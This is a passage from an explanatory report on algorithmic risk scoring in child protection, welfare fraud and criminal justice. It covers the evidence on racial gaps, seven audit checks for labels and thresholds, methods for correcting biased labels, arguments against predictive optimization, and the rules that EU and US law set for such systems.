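Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024), two of whom built the tool, compared racial gaps before and after its introduction in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. Before the tool was introduced, screeners were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child. The tool reduced this gap by about 3 points, although the overall reduction faded in later years. Among the highest-scoring families, where the default was to investigate, the reduction was larger and lasted.

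This can be consistent with the ACLU's finding that the tool labels more Black households high risk, because the two studies make different comparisons. The ACLU compared how the tool labels different racial groups, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared decisions made with and without the tool. Cheng and colleagues found that strictly following the tool's recommendations would have produced larger racial gaps than the screeners' decisions did. Staff using the tool may therefore have treated the groups more equally than either staff or the tool would have alone.

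The best evidence comes from the county in Colorado, because it uses a random comparison and an outcome that the agency doesn't decide. Between November 2020 and March 2022, Grimon and Mills randomized whether teams of social workers could see a family's score. The trial included 4,681 children. No score triggered an investigation by default, and teams were free to ignore the score. Grimon and Mills then looked for signs of harm in hospital records from across the state.

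Children whose scores were available had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit also improved, by 0.05 standard deviations. That result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), and the researchers had chosen the six measures in advance but not how to combine them. Differences in harm between ethnic groups and between income groups seemed to halve, but this could have been chance. Only 4% of the children were Black, so the trial provides little evidence on the main dispute in Allegheny.

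The teams investigated the same share of families as before, and no more of those with high scores, so the improvement didn't come from following the scores. Their notes suggest that, with the score, they no longer had to piece together a family's history and had more time to discuss what had changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that a mandatory threshold would have made the results worse.

| | Rotterdam | Amsterdam | Allegheny | Colorado county |
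|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive label | Any breach of the rules, deliberate or not | Major error in an application | Removal from home within two years | Removal from home within two years |
| Source of the labels | Past fraud investigations | Past fraud investigations | Child-protection records | Child-protection records |
| Effect of a high score | Investigation of the top 10% | Closer look at the application | Investigation by default from 18 | Information for the team |
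| Compared with | Random selection | Caseworkers | The years before the tool | Teams without the score |
| Result | About 50% better | No better | More investigations led to services | Fewer injuries treated in hospital |

All four systems, including the one with the best results, learned from the agency's own past decisions. The Colorado trial shows that a score trained on an imperfect label can still help when people use it as one piece of information and have better evidence about the case. It doesn't show that Allegheny's default investigations help, or that a welfare office would get similar results from a ranking barely better than chance.

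An agency that abandons a model still needs to check the alternative. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers after its pilot, although it had found in its own test that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

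## How can a bad label or threshold be found and corrected?

Amsterdam learned that its model was no better than its caseworkers only when it ran a pilot with real applicants. An auditor can find many faults in labels and thresholds with easier checks. The seven checks described here begin with those that need only documents and code.

### Seven checks

The auditor first writes down, in one sentence and without naming any database, the question the operator wants answered. A child-protection office might ask, "Will this child come to serious harm in the next two years if nobody visits?" The question needs a time limit, and it has to specify what the operator does in the meantime, because a visit can change the answer. Writing it with the people who act on the flags takes an afternoon and shows whether they agree on what they want to know. Chicago's police would have had to decide whether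 they were looking for people in danger or people who were dangerous to others. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes questions for this stage, so that an agency writes down why it thinks a prediction is justified.

The auditor then compares the sentence with the label as coded. This means reading the program that sorted past cases into positive and negative, because a written description of the label may be out of date or wrong. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) compares the intended outcome with the label for eight systems, including these four.

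| System | What the operator wants to know | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's suicide tool | Risk of suicide | Whether someone judged the user to be at high risk |
| EAB Navigate, for colleges | Whether a student will drop out | Varies by college, such as enrolment until next autumn or graduation within four years |
| HireVue, for employers | Job performance | Varies by job, such as sales, staying a year or client ratings |
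| Velogica, for life insurers | Risk of insuring someone | Death, or letting the policy lapse |

A student who graduates after five years is a success under one of the college definitions and a failure under the other. Facebook's label records a reviewer's opinion, so a model that predicted it perfectly would reproduce the reviewers' mistakes. Reading the code can also catch obvious errors, like the one behind the British police model's figures of 54% and 74%. This takes a programmer a few days if the operator has the code, but an agency that bought a finished product may not have it.

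If more than one label seems plausible, the auditor can train a model on each and count how many flags go to different people. Suppose each model flags 1,000 people and the two lists share 700 names. Some names would change even if the label stayed the same, so the auditor should also train two models on the *same* label with different samples of past cases. If those lists differ by 80 names, the choice of label accounts for roughly 220 of the 300 changes. This check needs little beyond computing time, and the hospital study used it to find that a new label could nearly double the Black share of the top group. It doesn't show which label is right, and agreement can be misleading. Models trained on arrests and on convictions may produce similar lists because both labels leave out offences that the police never recorded.

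A stronger check is to compare the scores with an outcome that wasn't used to build the model, as the Colorado trial did with hospital injuries. If two groups with the same score differ in the new outcome, the label is probably biased, unless the new outcome is also biased. Hospital records, for example, miss injuries that nobody treated. The check may involve linking records from two agencies, which can take months and requires access to private data. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small subset of people when collecting it for everyone would cost too much. A few hundred cases may be too few to train a model but enough to choose between two existing ones.

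#### Looking for the people the system missed

None of these checks finds the positives whom nobody investigated, so the operator also has to investigate a random sample of people the system did not flag. This is affordable where positives are common. Rotterdam found breaches in 21% of its random investigations, and about 400 random investigations are enough to estimate a rate like that to within four percentage points.

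Missed cases are much harder to count when the outcome is rare. The welfare office in the earlier example flagged 5,750 of 100,000 people and missed 200 of the 1,000 serious frauds. If it investigated a random 1,000 of the 94,250 people it did not flag, it would expect to find about two frauds, and one such sample in eight would contain none. To estimate the number of missed frauds to within 25%, it would have to investigate more than 20,000 people. It can reduce this work by checking a larger share of the people just below the threshold and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. If 100 of the missed frauds are among the 5,000 people with the next-highest scores, 1,000 random checks in that group would find about 20.

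These checks also affect people nobody suspects, so the office should use the least intrusive check that works, such as asking for a bank statement instead of searching a home.

In a bail system, outcomes are missing for the defendants who were jailed, and a court can't release dangerous defendants at random to see what happens. Lakkaraju and colleagues instead use differences between judges. If cases reach judges more or less at random, the most lenient judges' records show what happened to defendants whom stricter judges would have detained.

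#### Thresholds and a record of changes

Once the auditor has scores and outcomes, they can report the number of flags, the precision and the miss rate at a range of thresholds with almost no extra work. The report should also give the precision among the people whom each lower threshold adds, because the overall precision can hide how few of them are flagged correctly. When the welfare office lowered its threshold in the first section's example, precision fell to 8% overall, but only 2% of the 5,050 additional flags were correct.

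The results used to check a threshold should come from the place where the operator uses the system. Wang and colleagues cite research on the Public Safety Assessment which found that violent reoffending in some jurisdictions was less than a tenth as common as in the tool's training data, so the thresholds led courts to detain too many people. But if the label is wrong, the precision and the miss rate will be wrong at every threshold.

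The last check is whether the operator's records give the date and reason for every change in the definition, the scored population or the threshold. The operator should also keep a few hundred old cases and have staff judge them again whenever the definition changes, to separate label drift from a real change in behaviour. An operator that skips this may be unable to work out later what a flag meant in a given year.

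### Leaving out a feature

When an audit finds a biased label and there is no better one, the developer can sometimes improve the model by giving it less information. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove when this works.

Let Y be the true outcome, such as a new crime, and Y' the proxy label, such as a new arrest. Let X be the features the model will use in any case and Z the feature in question. The complex model C predicts Y' from X and Z, and the simple model S predicts it from X alone. The difference between their average squared errors in predicting the *true* outcome is

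E[(C − Y)²] − E[(S − Y)²] = E[Var(C | X)] − 2 × E[Cov(C, Y | X)]

The first term on the right, which can't be negative, measures how much Z changes the scores of people who are alike on X. The second measures whether those changes go in the right direction, with higher scores for people who are more likely to have the true outcome. If they go in the wrong direction, the covariance is negative, the whole right-hand side is positive, and the simple model is better.

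In their example of men with equal arrest records, Z is whether a man lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Men who live in one may be less likely to offend again but more likely to be arrested. Suppose the two groups are the same size and have these rates.

| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 40% | 20% |
| New crime | 45% | 55% |
| Score from the complex model | 40% | 20% |
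| Score from the simple model | 30% | 30% |

The complex model predicts arrests perfectly, but its scores differ from the true risks by 5 and 35 points. The simple model's scores are off by 15 and 25 points, so its average squared error is about a third lower than the complex model's.

The equation also covers features that point in the right direction but exaggerate. With two neighbourhoods, including the neighbourhood reduces the error only if the gap in crime is more than half as large as the gap in arrests. Here the heavily policed area would need a crime rate more than ten points higher. (This rule applies to squared error. An operator who only needs people in the right order may find the feature useful at a smaller gap.)

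Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on records of 25,918 felony cases from a large US county. Their simple model used age and past arrests, and their complex model also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Nobody knew which defendants had really committed new crimes, so the researchers simulated new crimes under a range of assumptions. The simple model ranked people better when those arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to offend than others with the same age and record. The complex model ranked people better when that group was sufficiently more likely to offend.

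A second test used the artificial patient data from the hospital study to compare two models that predicted cost. The simpler model left out past costs and demographic facts, which reduced the number of features from 150 to 128. At every programme size, the simpler model enrolled more Black patients and more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases. The developer could therefore have reduced the harm done by the cost label without replacing it.

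A developer has to assume how the feature relates to the true outcome, Y, or find outside evidence, which sometimes exists. For example, one study cited by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used the movement of mobile phones to estimate how much people speed in different neighbourhoods, then compared the estimates with speeding tickets. If the label differs from Y only by random noise, the theorem gives no reason to drop any feature, and more features generally help.

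### Correcting for recording errors

Another approach keeps the label and adjusts for its error rates. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, use two. Let α be the share of true negatives whom the records count as positive, and β the share of true positives whom they count as negative. If someone's true risk is *p*, the chance *q* of a positive record is

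*q* = (1 − β)*p* + α(1 − *p*), so *p* = (*q* − α) / (1 − α − β)

With α at 5% and β at 40%, for example, a recorded risk of 16% means a true risk of 20%.

The method applies this correction during training by changing how much each past case counts. Suppose the records label half of all positives as negative but label every negative correctly. For each recorded positive, there is then another among the recorded negatives. The method therefore counts each recorded positive as two positives and subtracts one negative. This doesn't identify which negatives are mislabelled, but it corrects the totals over many cases.

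The operator's decisions can change the error rates. Guerdan and colleagues reanalysed the hospital data and found that using cost to measure need wrongly classed 37% of low-need patients as high-need overall, but 64% of those in the care-management programme, perhaps because closer supervision led to more treatment. It missed 38% of high-need patients overall and 13% of those in the programme. The method therefore uses separate error rates for people who did and didn't receive help. It also gives more weight to types of people who rarely received the decision in question, so that the training data resemble the whole population.

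#### Where the error rates come from

A developer who doesn't know α and β can estimate them from two of three outside facts, which Guerdan and colleagues call anchors. If some people are known to have no risk, their recorded positive rate equals α, because every positive record among them is an error. If some people are certain to be positive, the share of them with a negative record equals β. The third anchor is the true base rate, which might come from a survey. In the example above, the developer might find a recorded rate of 5% among people known to have no risk, a recorded rate of 16% overall, and a survey estimate of 20%. These figures imply a β of 40%.

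Guerdan and colleagues first tested the method on 60,000 simulated cases with several combinations of error rates. A model that ignored both recording errors and the effects of past decisions was right 47–56% of the time. The corrected model reached 73–75% when it was given the true error rates, close to the 77% of a model trained on true outcomes. When it had to estimate the error rates, it reached only 65–69%.

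They also used data from two experiments, a health insurance lottery in Oregon and a job training programme, and changed some labels at random. When given the correct error rates, the method estimated the effects of insurance and training about as well as a model trained on the original labels. It did badly when it assumed that some people were certain to be positive. In the Oregon data, even the person at highest risk had only about an 85% chance of a new diagnosis. A developer with only the faulty labels could not have discovered this.

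The method also assumes that the records include everything that influenced both the past decision and the outcome. This fails if a judge acted on a sign of risk that nobody wrote down. Everyone must also have had some chance of receiving each decision. The most restrictive assumption is that labels have the same error rates for everyone who received the same decision. Anna's and Beth's groups, with recording rates of 90% and 50%, don't meet it. When it holds, the recorded risks already rank people correctly among those who received the same decision, so the correction mainly repairs the probabilities and the comparison between decisions. Guerdan and colleagues suggest combining it with methods for groups that have different error rates, but the developer would then need anchors for every group.

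### Replacing the features with a rubric

Models that learn from documents instead of database entries usually work from an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied what happens when the labels for such a model favour men.

The researchers used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each one from 4 to 20, and the researchers treated these scores as the truth. They then made biased labels by adding an average of *b* points to men's scores and subtracting *b* points from women's, and trained models to predict the biased scores without using gender as an input.

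From the embeddings, a model could still tell a man's application from a woman's 99.6% of the time when it saw one of each. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other cues, the figure was 81.3%. To measure the effect on scores, they made a male and a female version of each application. The male version scored about −0.64 + 1.82*b* points higher than the female version, or about 1.2 points higher when *b* was 1. As *b* rose to 2.5, the share of women in the top fifth fell almost to zero, and the average true score of the chosen applicants also fell.

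Isley and colleagues then replaced the embeddings with a *rubric*, a list of 396 things that admissions staff considered important, such as grades, work experience and what the letters of recommendation contained. A language model scored every application on each item. These scores predicted gender poorly (61.7%, where guessing gives 50%), and the gap between the male and female versions almost disappeared. At every level of bias, the rubric model selected the group with the most equal numbers of men and women and the highest average true score. Adding the embeddings back made the model better at predicting the biased scores and worse at predicting the true ones, as expected from the theorem about dropping features.

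The −0.64 means that the original model slightly favoured women before anyone added bias to the labels. The researchers found no significant gender gap in the officers' scores once they accounted for the rubric, so they think the embeddings missed some relevant facts and the model used gender as a substitute. They suggest that this could also explain why an Amazon hiring tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's", which most people attribute to biased hiring records. An auditor or developer who assumes the wrong cause might replace a sound label.

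The test favoured the rubric because the same programme's staff supplied both the "true" scores and the criteria, so anything they all overlook would be missing from both. The bias also depended only on gender, which the rubric mostly excludes. When the researchers simulated labels that favoured economics, business and engineering graduates, the quality of the chosen group declined as the bias grew, because the rubric records what people studied. A rubric for police would have a similar weakness, since officers would almost certainly want it to include past arrests. Writing a rubric also takes a lot of expert time, and Isley and colleagues have tested theirs in only one programme.

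### Should some of these systems not be built?

Wang and colleagues argue that repairs like these do not address a larger problem with *predictive optimization*, their term for using machine learning to predict a person's future and making a decision about that person based on the prediction. They argue that such a system should be presumed illegitimate until its developer shows otherwise.

Wang and colleagues imagine a state that drops its minimum driving age and gives licences to teenagers with a low predicted risk of an accident. Accidents are rare, so the developers use speeding violations as the label. Wealth and neighbourhood turn out to predict risk, so families move house to improve their children's scores. Teenagers who fail can't find out why, and those who pass drive less carefully because they believe they are safe. Most people would reject this scheme, and Wang and colleagues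 think we accept similar ones in courts and welfare offices only because we are used to them.

Wang and colleagues identify seven flaws in systems that classify people. The labels may not match the target outcome, and the training data may differ from the people scored. Good predictions may also lead to bad decisions. For example, tutoring won't help a student who is likely to leave college because of a move to another city. Social outcomes are hard to predict, and error rates differ between groups. People can't easily contest a score, and some will change their behaviour to get a better one. Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence of every flaw in each of the eight systems they examined, including COMPAS and the Allegheny tool. For some systems, most of the evidence was partial or came from a similar product, because the developers had disclosed so little.

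Better engineering can reduce several of these flaws, but often by giving up the speed or savings in staff time that made the system attractive. An agency that runs experiments to learn whom its help benefits may wait years for results. An agency that explains every flag and hears appeals saves much less staff time.

#### The reply

The usual reply is that people have the same faults. Judges and caseworkers also work from incomplete records, and they can be inconsistent and prejudiced in ways that are harder to measure. Amsterdam's caseworkers, for example, had biases too. Wang and colleagues accept much of this argument, and cite the claim that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased humans. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in 1954 that statistical formulas predict at least as well as clinicians, and later reviews have mostly supported him.

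This reply is strongest when the records measure the target outcome well. When they don't, comparing accuracy unfairly favours the model. For example, a screener trying to protect children from harm may predict removals less accurately than a model trained on them, even if the screener is better at spotting harm.

A third option is a simple public rule. Wang and colleagues give the example of early Covid-19 vaccines in the United States, which went first to groups such as health workers and older people rather than to those a model ranked at highest risk of death. People could understand and debate these categories, and could work out when their turn would come. Where a college has more qualified applicants than places, they suggest a lottery among those who meet a minimum standard. They also cite research finding that, for many tasks, a formula simple enough to calculate by hand is about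 as accurate as machine learning.

A simple rule can still be bad, like the Los Angeles police's vaguely worded points formula. Supporters of prediction also complain that agencies seldom test whether simple rules achieve their aims. Apart from the retraining, the seven checks would be useful for these rules too.

The case for putting the burden of proof on developers seems strongest when a flag can lead to jail or the loss of a child and the person can't go elsewhere. Wang and colleagues set a lower bar for systems that offer opportunities or have minor consequences. Their definition also leaves out many systems that flag people for something already true of them, such as breast cancer screening, which looks for existing disease, and the NSA's search for people who were already couriers. Bad labels and low base rates can affect those systems just as much.

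### What the law requires

After a lender turned down a woman in Germany, she asked the credit agency SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its methods in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. EU data protection law allows such decisions only in limited cases, such as when the person has consented, and requires safeguards.

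An agency therefore can't avoid these rules just by having an employee approve the software's recommendations. But the ruling doesn't specify how much influence the software can have before the rules apply. If staff at a European welfare office followed 61% of its flags, as Allegheny's screeners did, lawyers could probably argue either way about whether the rules applied.

#### The AI Act

Since February 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Software may still help people assess someone's involvement in a crime if they already have objective, verifiable facts linked to it. A list like Chicago's would probably be illegal in the EU if police relied on the scores alone. If officers combined the scores with intelligence they had gathered themselves, they could argue that the assessment was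 not based solely on profiling. The ban doesn't cover forecasts about places. The Act also exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes, so it would not apply to a system like Lavender.

The Act classes many other uses as high-risk, including credit scoring, decisions about public benefits and most police risk assessments. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, examine their data for bias, document the design and allow for human oversight. These duties have not started. An amendment postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act. For AI built into regulated products, it postponed them from August 2027 to August 2, 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). One reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards. They published the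 first standard in October 2026. The amendment didn't delay the bans already in force, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026).

Even once the duties begin, providers may not know how to fulfil them. Ceccon and colleagues note that the rules require providers to look for bias but don't define how. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), makes one of the checks easier by letting more companies and agencies use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias.

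#### Who decides that a tool is high-risk?

Under the AI Act, a provider may conclude that its system poses no significant risk even if the system's use is on the high-risk list. The provider must still register the system and document its reasons, which the authorities can ask to see. This exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, so it would exclude most systems that score individuals.

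American agencies have more freedom. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires federal agencies to test and monitor "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a "principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. It presumes that certain uses are high-impact, but an agency may decide otherwise if it documents its reasons. An agency that sees its scores as one factor among many can therefore argue that the requirements don't apply.

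A 2023 California law requires an inventory of high-risk automated systems, including those that assist with decisions about criminal justice. The state's technology department asked nearly 200 public bodies and relied on their own accounts of what they used. None reported having a high-risk system, according to a 2025 article by the news organisation CalMatters. Yet the prison service used scores for the risk of reoffending, including COMPAS. The unemployment office had stopped payments on 1.1 million claims in late 2020 after software flagged them as possible fraud. About 600,000 of those claims later proved legitimate, so at most 45% of the flags were correct.

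#### Do operators have to disclose the label or the threshold?

None of these rules requires an operator to publish its label or threshold. The AI Act comes closest for labels. Providers will have to explain in their technical documentation what the system is designed to optimise and what the data are supposed to measure, but this documentation goes to regulators, not to the public or the people flagged. The public register will contain only a short description of each system, and entries for police and migration systems will go in a section the public can't see.

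Individuals may be able to learn more by asking about their own case. A mobile phone company refused a woman in Austria a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. In February 2025 the EU court ruled that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the company had used her data, and that a regulator or court must weigh any claim of trade secrecy. The explanation could include how far different data would have changed the result. Someone in her position might learn how close they came to the threshold without learning the threshold itself.
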